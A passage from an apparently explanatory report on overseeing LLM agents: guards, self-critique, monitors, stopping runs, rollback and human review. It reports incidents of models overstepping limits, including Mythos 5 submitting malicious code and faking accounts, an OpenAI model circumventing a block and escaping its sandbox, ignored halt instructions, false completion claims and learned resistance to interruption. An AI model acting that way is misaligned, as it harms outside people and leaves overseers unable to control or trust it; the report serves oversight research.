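Feedback preserved or improved the agents' usefulness with almost no loss of security. The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, because the system that ended runs also had a separate filter on its inputs. The content of the feedback also mattered. On Agent Security Bench, attacks against the Qwen agent succeeded 7% of the time when it received the full analysis and 26% when it received only a safety rating. Feedback from TS-Guard doesn't always help, as its results in TRIAD's loop showed.

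Feedback helps less when the user's request is itself harmful, because the agent has no legitimate task to complete. On AgentHarm, Mou and colleagues' GPT-4o agent refused 96.6% of harmful requests when the guard ended the run and 94.3% when it returned feedback. In *Can Benign Skills Induce Misaligned Behavior in LLM Agents?*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested agents that had written procedures for common tasks, using a guard that always ends the run instead of returning feedback. Across three benchmarks, the guard lowered the share of harmful requests that led to an unsafe action by 24 to 46 percentage points. The agents' success rate on harmless tasks fell by 5.8 points on average.

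Ending the run can also come too late. On one of the three benchmarks, which covers long computer tasks, the guarded agent achieved the harmful goal in only 3.1% of runs but took at least one unsafe action in 20%. The guard had allowed those actions, either because it misjudged them or because each looked acceptable on its own.

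## Can the agent, or a second model, judge the run as a whole?

A guard that judges one call at a time can miss a harmful sequence of individually acceptable steps, so at least one hook has to review the whole run. The harness can prompt the agent to do this, since the record is already in its context, or send the record to a second model. Using the agent takes little extra computation, but it relies on the model to find its own mistakes. A second model reads the record afresh, but it takes longer and may lack a fact needed to find the mistake.

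### Critique and retry

Developers often have an agent check its own work in a loop of critique and retry:

1. The agent attempts the task.
2. The harness asks the same model what is wrong with the attempt.
3. The harness adds the criticism to the context, and the agent revises its work or starts again.
4. The loop ends when the model finds nothing to criticise or reaches a limit on attempts.

Step 2 is the weak point because the model gets no new information there unless something else, such as a failing test, supplies it. An agent that reread the branch run would find a valid command, a confirmation from the server and a request to clean up old branches. *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error* (Pakhomov, Pang et al., 2026) cites earlier work in which a critique-and-revise loop did not help on its own.

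An experiment by Lin and colleagues separated the effect of the information in a hint from the effect of being prompted to look again. Correction accuracy was 35.6% with no hint, 46.3% with a placebo hint and 78.7% with a correct one. About a quarter of the improvement therefore came from the prompt to look again, and the rest depended on what the hint contained. AgentTether's diagnosis of a failed run likewise helped because it gave the agent information it hadn't worked out for itself.

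Long runs make self-critique harder. A model succeeds less often once its context contains its own earlier mistakes, and according to research that Pakhomov and colleagues review, larger models are also affected. An agent that criticises its work at the end of a long, faulty run still has those mistakes in its context.

### Checks when the agent declares completion

A harness can also wait until the agent says it is finished and then test whether it is, as Claude Code's stop hook allows.

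Agents sometimes declare success wrongly. Pakhomov and colleagues studied 1,350 runs of AgentCE-Bench, a benchmark in which an agent fills the empty squares of a grid, such as a weekly plan of meals and venues. The agent queries tools to find the right value for each square, then commits it. The agent declared the task done in 1,074 runs, and in 393 of those (37%) the grid held a wrong value that the agent's own receipt had confirmed.

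A receipt is the tool's reply to an action. These receipts were accurate, because the agent really had set the value, but they said nothing about whether it was the right one. Gat's rule that a component should detect its own failures doesn't help here, since the tool hadn't failed. A finish-time check has to compare the result with something other than the agent's record:

| Check at completion | Effect on the 393 wrong values | In the branch run |
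|---|---|---|
| Ask the agent whether it has finished | Probably misses them, as the agent has just said yes | It reports fourteen removals |
| Look for a receipt for every write | Misses them, as the tool confirmed each one | The server confirmed the deletion |
| Compare the log with the stored data | Misses them, as the data matches what the agent wrote | The fourteen branches are gone, as logged |
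| Compare the stored data with the task's requirements | Catches them, if the harness has the requirements | Detects a breach of "local branches only", after the loss |

The 37% figure shows that an agent's claim that it has finished can be unreliable even when every tool works. It is not an estimate for coding agents in everyday use, because researchers can set the difficulty of AgentCE-Bench, and a harder setting would presumably produce more errors.

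Harnesses rarely have an answer key, so another model often makes the last comparison in the table. Pakhomov and colleagues chose not to rely on a model judge, citing a finding that no language model judge exceeded 70% precision, which means that at least three in ten of each judge's positive verdicts were wrong. Code is the better choice where it can make the comparison, as with a test suite or a list of protected branches.

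### Asked one way, acting another

A model can also judge its conduct correctly and continue anyway. The best evidence comes from a security incident at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models. In July 2026, AISI gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise that required retrieving a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI had left internet access on and the model's cyber safeguards off.

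Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 went beyond the exercise in nine of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organisations. In the worst run, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. During the attack, Mythos 5 described the maintainer as a simulated part of the exercise. AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) states that no real-world harm resulted.

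Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested whether that false description explained the attack:

1. They took the run just before the model submitted the code, in the form of the summary that a harness writes when the context fills up.
2. They added up to 16 clarifications to the summary, indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise and that the internet was real.
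3. They let the model continue from each version, with a simulator supplying the tool results so that nothing reached the real internet.
4. Separately, they asked the model whether the attack was in scope and whether it would harm a real person.

After about four clarifications, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that the attack was harmful and out of scope. Yet it continued attacking in all 25 runs that included all 16 clarifications. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it continued in 3 of 25. An explicit prohibition was far more effective than facts from which the model could have inferred one, much as a stated scope helped the coding agents that Yang and colleagues tested. Even so, 3 in 25 is a high failure rate for a plain instruction.

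The gap between answers and actions also appears in models other than Mythos 5. Six of the seven models compared often attacked even in situations where, when asked, they said an attack would harm real people. Only three models showed a clear gap when the question was simply whether the maintainer was real, so the result depends partly on the wording. The seventh model, Claude Opus 5.5, did not attack, but it more often mentioned in its reasoning that it might be in an alignment test, which makes its restraint harder to interpret.

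An agent's good answers about harm therefore don't guarantee that it will act on them. The harness could still make use of them, for example by asking a separate copy of the model about each risky call and blocking the call if the copy objects. That would probably have failed in this incident, because the copy would have worked from the agent's own summary. Without the clarifications, Mythos 5 usually didn't recognise the attack as harmful and out of scope.

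The timing of the question matters too. Järviniemi and colleagues asked Mythos 5 a question about the maintainer after every turn of the runs with 16 clarifications. The further the model got into the task, the more often it answered that the maintainer was simulated, although the evidence didn't support this. If the question is asked only at the end of a run, the answer may be at its least reliable.

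Järviniemi and colleagues also catalogued 15 kinds of invalid argument that the model made, all of which supported the conclusion that let the task continue. One of the most common was that the maintainer must be a planted character because the project contained an instruction file for an AI coding assistant, but a human developer who uses such an assistant would have the same file. The researchers call this pattern motivated reasoning. They suspect that training rewarded it because it helps to complete tasks, but they could not check this without access to Anthropic's training data.

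### OpenAI's long-running model

By the time of that incident, OpenAI had already concluded that it needed a monitor for whole runs. Its *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes an internal model built to work alone for very long periods. In one case, while trying to solve a problem, the model found that other systems had submitted successful solutions, which were private. It tried to obtain them, and an automatic check blocked it. The model then got around the check through a series of steps that each looked acceptable but together led towards an outcome nobody would have approved.

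Persistence made such cases more likely. In another case, the user had told the model to post its results only to an internal channel, but the benchmark it was working on asked for a public submission. The model spent an hour finding a way out of its sandbox, the restricted environment it ran in, and submitted the results publicly. Earlier models had given up at that point. A veto that sends an agent back to try again relies on the agent to look for a permitted route, but this model kept looking for any way to submit, whether or not it was allowed.

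OpenAI paused internal access. Before restoring it, the company wrote new tests based on the incidents, trained the model to remember instructions better over long runs, and made sessions easier for users to inspect. It also added a monitor that reads the whole trajectory as it develops, looking for signs that the model is bypassing a limit set by the user or by OpenAI. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who can let the work continue if the alarm was false.

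OpenAI tested the new safeguards by replaying a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misaligned actions, and OpenAI judged all the ones they missed to be low in severity. It has reported no serious circumvention in the several weeks after it restored access.

This evidence is encouraging but thin. OpenAI gives no counts, so we can't compare the monitor's miss rate with those of other monitors. It also gives no false positive rate, though it says the first version was deliberately cautious and that it has since reduced unnecessary interruptions. The model didn't always repeat its earlier behaviour in the replay, so some incidents may not have tested the monitor at all. The incidents had also guided OpenAI's repairs, which makes them an easier test than failures nobody has seen yet. The blogger thezvi makes the related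 objection in *OpenAI shares some alignment problems* that repeatedly patching the latest problem leaves the underlying cause in place.

The severity ratings are also open to some doubt. In one of the missed cases, the model issued a command to kill every process it had permission to kill on a machine. The command timed out before it ran, so the event was minor if judged by its result. But a monitor has to decide before the result is known, and by that standard this monitor missed a destructive action.

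### Facts from outside the transcript

OpenAI's model said in its reasoning and in its messages to the user that it was getting around the check, so a reviewer only had to read the text to catch it. Mythos 5 would have been harder to catch, because its reasoning often presented the attack as part of the exercise or didn't mention harm at all. Across the models that Järviniemi and colleagues studied, between 11% and 57% of the attacking runs contained explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems.

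A reviewer that accepts the agent's account will repeat its mistakes. Järviniemi and colleagues report Anthropic's finding that its offline monitor, which reads transcripts afterwards, would probably not have flagged an earlier incident with the same model, because the model justified its actions with invalid reasoning. In four such incidents, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Claude's instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the real internet. A second model given the same instructions would have started from the same false premise.

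The harness can supply facts that don't depend on the agent's account, such as which outside addresses a run has contacted. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, its security team noticed the incident this way, by detecting unusual data transfers leaving the research systems, and then investigated the agents.

*From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 71 works on recording what agents do, points out that information can influence a decision without supporting it. The instruction file in the maintainer's project influenced Mythos 5's conclusion but was not evidence for it. A log that records only what the agent read before it acted would make the decision look well founded, so the reviewer also has to check whether each source supports the claim drawn from it. The reviewer also can't rely on a log that the agent can edit, yet the survey finds that few systems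 report making their records tamper-evident, meaning that any later alteration would show.

### Review after the run

Many monitors read a run only after it ends. OpenAI's internal system of March 2026, for example, used GPT-5.4 Thinking, then the company's most capable model, to review internal coding sessions within 30 minutes of completion, with access to the agent's reasoning and tool calls. That delay is short for a session that lasts twenty minutes and changes files that someone can restore. But because the review starts only after the session ends, a model that works for a week could go unreviewed for a week.

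OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (October 2026) describes a system with more stages, which aims instead to let people intervene before an incident escalates. Layer 0 is a set of activation probes, which read a model's hidden states. Layer 1 is a model that reviews the agent's work, layer 2 is an agent that investigates, and layer 3 is an automated investigation. People then respond to the findings. This order makes sense because probes take so little computation that they can run on nearly everything, while an investigation can take longer on the few cases that reach it.

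Coverage matters as much as accuracy, because a monitor can't catch anything in runs it never receives. For *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*, Rein and Kaufman (2026) spent three weeks checking how much of the agents' work OpenAI's monitoring covered and whether agents could subvert it. They work for outside organisations but had access to OpenAI's internal code and staff. They found a number of new vulnerabilities in the system as it stood on 21 July.

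When Anthropic searched its past evaluations, it first scanned about 141,000 transcripts in which it thought Claude might have had internet access, and found three incidents. This search missed a set of transcripts in which Claude also had access. Anthropic scanned those in August and found a fourth incident, from January. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first pass looked for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts (about 2%) this pass flagged. The wider search found the four known incidents again and no others as serious.

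Finding all four incidents again is weaker support than the size of the search suggests. A search with an independent 50% chance of missing each incident would still find all four about 6% of the time. The known cases probably also influenced what Anthropic looked for. The main drawback of late review is the delay. In the fourth incident, the outside organisation learned of the intrusion more than half a year after it happened.

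Late review is still worth doing, because it can change how developers treat the next run, give them new tests, and help them measure a model's alignment. For these purposes, a verdict a day late is nearly as useful as an immediate one. OpenAI turned its incidents into new tests, and its *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists monitoring internal use as one way it measures a model's alignment, alongside fixed tests and adversarial audits.

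### How much of the run to wait for

A monitor that waits for more of the run can judge its purpose better, but the agent does more in the meantime. Järviniemi and colleagues' larger experiment shows how this plays out. They gave eight models 100 simulated hacking exercises and recorded how far each run progressed towards an attack on an outsider:

1. The model investigates a third party.
2. It prepares an attack.
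3. It creates a fake identity.
4. It influences a human reviewer.
5. It delivers malicious code.

The first two stages have no effect outside the exercise. All eight models often reached stage 1, including two that never delivered an attack, so a monitor that stopped every run there would raise many false alarms. Mythos 5 reached stage 5 in 60% of its runs, but a monitor that waited until then would be too late to prevent the fake accounts. The best moment to intervene is between stages 2 and 3, when the run's purpose is fairly clear and nobody outside has been affected yet. The choice makes a large difference for Claude Opus 4.8, which created a fake identity in 54 of 200 runs but delivered malicious code in only about 16. More deliveries might have followed if most of its runs had not filled the context and ended early.

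To catch that moment, a monitor has to review the run repeatedly, and each review covers a longer record. Suppose a run has *n* passes, each adding *s* tokens (the word fragments that models process), and the monitor rereads everything after every *k* passes. It then reads

*T* = *sn*(*n*/*k* + 1)/2

tokens in total. The table uses a run of 200 passes with 1,000 tokens each. Its last column assumes that each review of a harmless run has a 1% chance of a false alarm, independently of the others.

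| Review | Tokens read | Longest wait for a review | Chance of a false alarm in a harmless run |
|---|---|---|---|
| After every pass | 20.1 million | 1 pass | 87% |
| Every 20 passes | 1.1 million | 20 passes | 10% |
| Once, at the end | 0.2 million | 200 passes | 1% |

A provider can cut the computation by reusing its work on text the monitor has already processed. False alarms are harder to avoid. Successive reviews share most of their text, so their errors will tend to coincide, and the true figure for frequent review should be below 87%. But a user who has to dismiss an alarm in even a third of harmless sessions will soon stop reading the alarms.

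To keep each review short, the monitor should read the user's original instructions and a log of outside effects in full, and a shortened version of the rest. If it read only the last few passes, it would miss those instructions and the early steps that give the later ones their meaning. The harness or a separate model should write the shortened version, because an agent's own summaries can mislead. Mythos 5's summaries had misleadingly described real people as simulated, and Järviniemi and colleagues had to correct this wording before they could begin their experiments.

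## How can an agent be stopped midway without leaving damage?

When a monitor pauses a run or a user presses stop, the agent's completed actions remain in effect. If an agent is stopped after paying for a flight but before telling anyone, somebody still has to use or cancel the ticket. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of long-running agents, found a mechanism for rolling back changes in only 27 of the 435 works it covers. Designers of belief-desire-intention (BDI) agents worked on this problem well before language model agents existed.

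### Dropping, aborting, suspending and resuming

Harland, Morley and colleagues (2015), in *Aborting, suspending, and resuming goals and plans in BDI agents*, separate four operations:

- To drop a goal is to stop working on it and do nothing else.
- To abort it is to stop for good and run a clean-up procedure.
- To suspend it is to stop for now, with a clean-up procedure if the pause requires one.
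- To resume it is to start again, after any preparation that the restart requires.

Their example is an assistant that helps Alice submit a conference paper. Alice learns that she can't attend after the assistant has reserved a paper number from her company and asked her manager to clear the paper for publication. If the assistant just drops the goal, the manager may spend an afternoon reviewing a paper that nobody will submit. If it aborts the goal, it also cancels the request and releases the number.

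Aborting a task also differs from failing at it. *Aborting Tasks in BDI Agents* (Thangarajah, Harland and colleagues, 2007) points out that when a plan fails, the task is still needed, so the agent may reasonably try another plan, whereas an abort removes the need. A harness that reports a stop as a failed tool call therefore misleads the language model, which may look for another way to finish the task.

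The programmer attaches a clean-up method to each plan rather than to each action, because the plan is the unit that a BDI agent reasons about and per-action methods would add more overhead. These methods take new actions that leave things in a stable state. They don't try to run the plan backwards, since the manager can't unread a request.

The order matters when a goal has subgoals. To abort Alice's submission, the assistant works from the bottom up:

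1. It finds the subgoals in progress, which are getting clearance and tracking the writing.
2. It runs the clean-up method of each subgoal's plan, which cancels the clearance request, and then drops the subgoals.
3. Once no subgoal is active, it runs the clean-up method of the main plan, which releases the paper number.
4. It drops the main goal and does not try another plan for it.

To suspend its work, the assistant first marks the whole tree of goals as inactive, so that nothing continues while it decides what to do. It then suspends the main plan before its subgoals, because the main plan's method may abort some of the subgoals.

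An agent also has to check whether a suspended task should resume. In *Suspending and Resuming Tasks in BDI Agents*, Thangarajah, Harland and colleagues (2008) give each suspended goal a condition for when the agent should reconsider it. If an assistant has suspended Alice's laptop purchase for lack of money, new funding prompts it to reconsider, but Alice may no longer want the laptop. By default, the agent also checks the conditions that must hold throughout the plan and aborts the plan if one has become false. Some steps have to be repeated. Alice's company allows clearance requests only for active work, so suspending the submission cancels the request, and resuming it means sending a new one.

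Harland and colleagues demonstrated this in a prototype but did not measure how well it works. They assume that clean-up methods never fail and that single actions always run to completion. Someone also has to write the clean-up methods in advance. In *Handling abort commands for household kitchen robots* (2024), Has, Groza and Pomarlan avoid this by using a planner. They define a safe kitchen, for instance one where perishable food is in the fridge, and when a cancel command arrives, the planner searches for steps that lead there from the current state. This works if someone can define a safe state, which is easier for a kitchen than for an inbox.

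### A booking abandoned after payment

How much clean-up can fix depends on what the agent has already done. *Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) sorts actions into four classes. The table applies them to an invented travel booking that the user cancels partway through.

| Step | Class | What clean-up can do |
|---|---|---|
| Search for flights | Read-only | Nothing to undo |
| Add the trip to the calendar | Reversible | Delete the entry |
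| Buy a €400 ticket | Compensable | Cancel it for a €60 fee |
| Email a colleague the arrival time | Compensable | Send a correction |
| Pay a €100 non-refundable hotel deposit | Irreversible | Nothing |

If the user stops the agent just before it pays the deposit, aborting costs €60 and requires a second email. Just after the deposit, aborting costs €160. If the harness simply drops the task at that point, the user loses €500 unless somebody notices the ticket in time, and the colleague may go to the airport for no reason. A better model wouldn't reduce the €160, because it can't make the hotel refund the deposit. Developers can reduce it only by changing the tools or the order of the steps, for example by leaving the deposit until last.

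Database engineers have used the same idea since the 1980s in sagas, which divide a long transaction into smaller ones, each with an operation that compensates for it. SagaLLM applies this to language model agents. According to *POLAR* (2026), it prepares a compensating action for each step when it builds the workflow, and runs these actions in reverse order if the workflow fails. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) criticizes SagaLLM for relying on a language model to find the compensating call and its inputs, because the model can hallucinate either one. For example, a cancellation with the wrong booking number could cancel somebody else's trip.

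Users often want to change a task rather than cancel it. Zhai and colleagues propose finding the earliest compensable or irreversible action that conflicts with the new request and rolling back to just before it. In 1,008 runs with DeepSeek-V3, this rule produced results about as good as restarting and wasted 14.6 times fewer completed steps. However, the tools were simulated and had correct reversibility labels. The rule also undoes everything after the conflict, including work that still fits. If the user moved a flight by a day, the agent would also cancel a restaurant reservation it had made after booking the flight, even if the reservation was for the end of the week.

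### Asking a model to stop

A clean-up procedure only helps if the agent stops. In *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?*, Munirathinam (2026) tested whether agents obey a written instruction to halt. The agents were running a harmless server health check, and the instruction arrived after their first or second command.

None of the 40 runs with GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini stopped when instructed to. The agents ran about 2.5 more commands on average, which was roughly the rest of the task. When the instruction appeared at the end of a command's output, no agent mentioned it. When it arrived as a message in the conversation, all 20 agents acknowledged it and carried on. Gemini 2.5 Flash stopped 80% of the time in the same setup. In a separate test on six models, a check in the harness that ended the loop when it detected the halt marker worked 120 times out of 120, compared with 23% of the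 time when the model decided whether to stop.

These are old models, and finishing a read-only health check does no harm, so the figures are weak evidence of how a current model would respond to an urgent stop. A model trained to resist prompt injection may also ignore a halt in tool output, just as it may ignore an input check's corrections. The stop belongs in the harness because an agent can't make a tool call if nothing is there to run it, which also explains the harness's perfect score.

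A successful stop may not halt everything the user meant to stop. *Voice Agents* (2026), a survey of spoken assistants, treats stopping the speech, recovering the conversation and cancelling an action as separate outcomes. For example, a user who says "stop" may silence the agent without cancelling a payment.

### Changing the task midway

*When Users Change Their Mind* (Zou, Miao and colleagues, 2026) tests what agents do when the user interrupts with new information. Its benchmark, InterruptBench, adapts 165 web tasks, such as finding a route on a map or managing an online shop. Each interruption is an addition that supplies a missing requirement, a revision that corrects a mistake, or a retraction that removes a detail the user no longer wants. By default, the interruption arrives 60% of the way through the run.

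The table gives the results for additions. The last two columns count tasks whose outcome changed because of the message.

| Model | Success without the message | Success with it | Tasks recovered | Tasks lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 13% | 55% | 70 | 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 13% | 44% | 55 | 4 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 8% | 38% | 52 | 3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 12% | 30% | 35 | 5 |
| Qwen3 | 8% | 27% | 32 | 2 |
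| Mistral Large 3 | 8% | 22% | 27 | 5 |

Most agents that adapted did so within ten actions of the message. Revisions gave a similar result for Opus, which succeeded on 54% of tasks, while almost no agent succeeded without the correction. Retractions mattered less because agents often reached the right answer without the message, which mainly helped them finish sooner.

The low scores don't show how much harm the interruptions did, because no agent in the comparison had the full request from the start. The runs without a message had only the incomplete request. The models would probably have failed some of these tasks anyway. The test of repeated interruptions has the same problem. Opus rose from 5% with no messages to 42% with three, but each message contained information that the task required. Zou and colleagues also read DeepSeek's decline between the second and third messages as a sign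 that updates can interfere with each other, but the decline amounts to a single task.

In a typical failure, an agent was comparing walking and driving times to a university when the user added that the trip should start from a place called Randyland. The agent acknowledged the change but left the old starting point in the map's "From" field, so it reported times for the wrong route. Another agent given the same task edited the field and recalculated before answering.

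Older agents made the same mistake. *An Architectural Approach to Ensuring Consistency in Hierarchical Execution* (Wray and Laird, 2003) describes a simulated fighter pilot that counts the enemy planes, finds its side outnumbered and chooses a defensive tactic. One enemy then flees, but the stored count stays the same, so the pilot keeps defending when it should attack. Wray and Laird want the architecture to track which facts each assumption depends on, because a programmer who does this by hand has to foresee every interaction. After an interruption, a harness could similarly list the results that used the old starting point and require the agent to recompute them.

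Agents can also lose track of what they were doing. *Joi-Bench-Task* (2026) interrupted five voice agents as they were reporting results. The agents resumed the report 74% of the time after a simple pause and 49% of the time after a question, although their instructions required them to resume in both cases. Every agent answered the question, so the problem was remembering the unfinished report, which a harness could store as an open item.

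### When the history and the world disagree

An agent that resumes a task, or takes one over, depends on the history it receives. Developers may want to remove mistakes from this history, since models tend to do worse when their own errors are in the context. Pakhomov and colleagues tested what happens when the history omits a mistake whose effects remain in the environment.

Their first experiment used the grid-filling tasks in which agents had often stored wrong values. They froze 319 runs about two-thirds of the way through, each with a wrong value in the grid. They then prepared four versions of each run's history, left the wrong value in place, and had GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 continue from each version for up to 24 steps. They measured recovery, the share of the next few unfinished squares (counting wrongly filled ones as unfinished) that held the right value at the end.

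| History given to the model | Recovery |
|---|---|
| The original, with the error | 50% |
| The original plus a note with no useful content | 51% |
| The original plus a truthful note identifying the error and giving the correct value | 66% |
| A falsified version in which the agent had already stored the correct value | 44% |

The truthful note helped and the falsified history did harm, although both contained the correct value. About a third of the loss fell on squares that the history marked as finished, perhaps because a model has no reason to revisit them. The rest fell on other squares, and Pakhomov and colleagues have no explanation for that part.

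About three-quarters of the gain from the note came from the square whose answer it gave away. In a follow-up test, a warning that identified the error without supplying the correct value had no clear effect, so we shouldn't expect a 15-point improvement from a harness that can detect an error but can't supply the correct value. The experiment also doesn't fully isolate the effect of truthfulness, because the note came as a user message while the falsified value appeared in the agent's own action.

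The second experiment kept the history almost fixed and changed the world. It used AppWorld, a set of simulated everyday apps. Pakhomov and colleagues froze 65 tasks just after an agent's first successful change to the apps' data. They then chose separately whether the change was really in the database and whether its receipt reported success or failure. Over 1,040 continuations, the same two models completed the following shares of tasks:

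| | Change absent | Change present |
|---|---|---|
| Receipt reports success | 28% | 49% |
| Receipt reports failure | 45% | 38% |

The models did better with accurate receipts. A success receipt lowered the completion rate from 45% to 28% when the change was absent and raised it from 38% to 49% when the change was present. False failure receipts led to duplicates, which in the travel example would mean a second €400 ticket. In tasks where the change added a new record, Claude Sonnet 5 added it again in 51% of runs after a false failure receipt, compared with 4% after a true success receipt.

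The pattern was clear for six of the eight models tested. The interaction was 27 points in AppWorld but 4 points in a similar test on the grid tasks, so its size varies with the environment. The failure receipt also included a statement that no data had changed, which may account for some of the duplicates.

These results apply to rollback. A harness that rewinds the transcript to before the ticket purchase also has to cancel the ticket, or the agent will probably buy another. If it cancels the ticket, the purchase receipt can't remain the latest record of it in the transcript. Zhai and colleagues' rule shortens the agent's context during rollback, so the harness has to tell the agent separately about anything it couldn't undo, such as the hotel deposit. Similarly, when a task is handed to another agent or a person, the successor needs the known errors and a list of what was done, what was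 undone and what remains uncertain, even if including them makes the history longer.

### Learning to avoid the stop button

An agent that learns from rewards can acquire a reason to resist being stopped. In *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), Orseau and Armstrong give the example of a warehouse robot that earns 0.6 for sorting a box indoors and 1 for carrying one in from outside. It rains half the time, and if the robot is outside when it rains, a person shuts it down and carries it in, so it earns nothing. The robot may learn to stay indoors, although its designers wanted it to go out. In a worse case, an agent might learn to disable its stop button.

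Whether this happens depends on the learning rule. Two standard rules, Q-learning and Sarsa, both estimate the value *Q* of each action by adding the immediate reward *r* to the discounted value of what comes next:

- Q-learning uses the best next action: *r* + *γ* max *Q*(*s*′, *a*′).
- Sarsa uses the next action the agent really takes: *r* + *γ* *Q*(*s*′, *a*′).

Here *s*′ is the next situation, *a*′ is an action available there, and *γ* is a discount on later rewards. Orseau and Armstrong treat an interruption as a temporary change in the robot's own behaviour, so a shutdown counts as an action the robot was forced to take. Suppose that *γ* is 0.9, that going outside earns nothing in itself, and that the task ends after one box. Under Q-learning, going outside is worth 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, because the best next action is to carry a box. This is more than 0.6, so the robot goes out. Under Sarsa,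 half of the next actions are shutdowns worth 0, so going outside is worth 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 and the robot stays in.

Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is safely interruptible, meaning that in the long run the agent learns to act as if nobody will interrupt it again. Sarsa isn't, but it becomes so if its update uses the action the agent would have chosen without the interruption. They also prove that even an idealised agent able to learn any computable deterministic environment can be safely interruptible in a weaker sense, which counters the claim that a sufficiently intelligent agent must resist shutdown. The proofs for Q-learning and Sarsa assume that the agent keeps trying every action in every situation, so interruptions must be infrequent enough to allow this.

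The guarantee doesn't automatically extend to several agents. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of two self-driving cars on a narrow road. Adam, in the front car, sometimes takes over and brakes, which slows both cars. The car behind learns to follow so closely that Adam is afraid to brake, even though his controls still work.

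Most language model agents don't update their weights during a task, so stopping one doesn't train it. During training, however, a stop that makes a run fail acts as a penalty, just as a veto can. Language model training mostly uses policy-gradient methods, and Orseau and Armstrong leave open whether these can be made safely interruptible, so their proofs offer little help here. Leaving stopped runs out of the training data could also cause problems, because they warn that removing interrupted histories can introduce its own bias.

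A model with fixed weights can still avoid a stop by reasoning about it. OpenAI's long-running model got around a check within a single run, and an agent that keeps notes between sessions could record which actions led to a pause and avoid them next time. Safe interruptibility covers neither case. It also gives an agent no reason to save its work before a stop, because the agent acts as if it will never be interrupted. Orseau and Armstrong suggest that scheduled interruptions, where the agent should wrap up its tasks beforehand, may need a completely different solution, so for now the harness has to prepare for the stop.

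### Where a stop is safest

The safest time to stop an agent is between transactions, when no work is half-finished. *Agentic Transaction* (2026) defines a transaction for agents as a bounded series of steps that takes effect only if it meets the task's conditions and otherwise has its effects undone or compensated.

Developers can make more of the run safe to stop by delaying its outside effects. *Cordon* (Chen and Dong, 2026) makes local changes on a separate copy and holds messages and other outward-facing actions in an outbox until the whole transaction is ready. If someone stops the agent before then, the harness can discard the copy and the held actions. This won't work when the agent needs a reply to continue, such as a booking number that exists only once it has paid. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) requires explicit authorisation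 before any step that no later action can compensate for.

When a stop does arrive in the middle, the harness can limit the damage as follows:

1. It refuses further tool calls from the run and discards any output that hasn't reached the user. *Serving a Revisable World* (2026) describes this as revoking the old execution's authority, and keeps whatever context is still valid for its successor.
2. It finds out what happened to any call in progress. A timeout doesn't show that a payment failed, so the harness should ask the payment service before anyone tries again. *Agent libOS* (2026) cites a method that gives each request a permanent identity, so that the receiving system can recognise a repeat and not carry it out twice.
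3. It saves a record of which effects are complete, which are unfinished and which are unknown.
4. It runs the clean-up steps. Like a fallback controller, these have to work without the component they replace, so the harness should prepare them before the action they compensate for. A cancellation is also an action with consequences, and should pass through the same checks as any other tool call.

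The harness should wait for a transaction to end only when a half-finished result is worse than a finished one. If an agent is moving money between accounts, a stop after the withdrawal but before the deposit leaves the money missing, so the harness should let the transfer finish or reverse it. If the agent is deleting fourteen branches, one command at a time, a stop after the third saves the other eleven. The harness therefore needs both an immediate stop and one that waits for the current transaction to end.

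## At which points does human review work?

In most agent products, a person decides whether to stop the agent, answers its permission prompts, approves its plans and responds to alarms from monitors. Designers tend to treat this person as the final safeguard. Researchers have only recently measured how well people do this job with language model agents, and some results are discouraging.

### How much has the machine already decided?

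Human-factors researchers studied a similar problem in cockpits and control rooms. In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) divide the work a machine can take over into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. In a hospital, for example, software could point out abnormal symptoms, combine them into a diagnosis, recommend a treatment or run the infusion pump. The degree of automation can differ between stages, so a doctor might accept an automatic diagnosis and still choose the treatment.

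In 2014 Onnasch and colleagues combined 18 experiments that compared more and less automated versions of the same system. A version counted as more automated if the machine took over a later stage or did more within a stage. The table gives Kendall's tau, a correlation between rankings that runs from −1 to 1.

| Effect of more automation on | All experiments | Experiments where the machine began choosing actions |
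|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | +0.51 | +0.68 |
| Performance when it fails and a person takes over | −0.34 | −0.90 |

People who had relied on more automation did worse when it broke down, especially if the machine had been choosing actions for them. Onnasch and colleagues suggest that choosing actions keeps a person aware of the situation. They recommend leaving people some part in choosing actions wherever it matters that they can take over.

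The −0.90 figure is weak evidence because only two of the six experiments used for that column measured a takeover. Jamieson and Skraaning also doubt that such data can predict performance in complex workplaces, which they think are fundamentally different from simple systems.

By the time a coding agent asks permission, it has already gathered the information, analysed it and chosen a command, so the person can only veto it. Vetoing is easier than taking over the agent's work, but the person still has to know what is going on. *Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014) comes closer to this case. When a computer found and identified targets but pilots controlled the weapon release, the pilots responded faster on a monitoring task than under full automation, though this doesn't show that they would have refused a wrong target.

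### One dangerous command among the prompts

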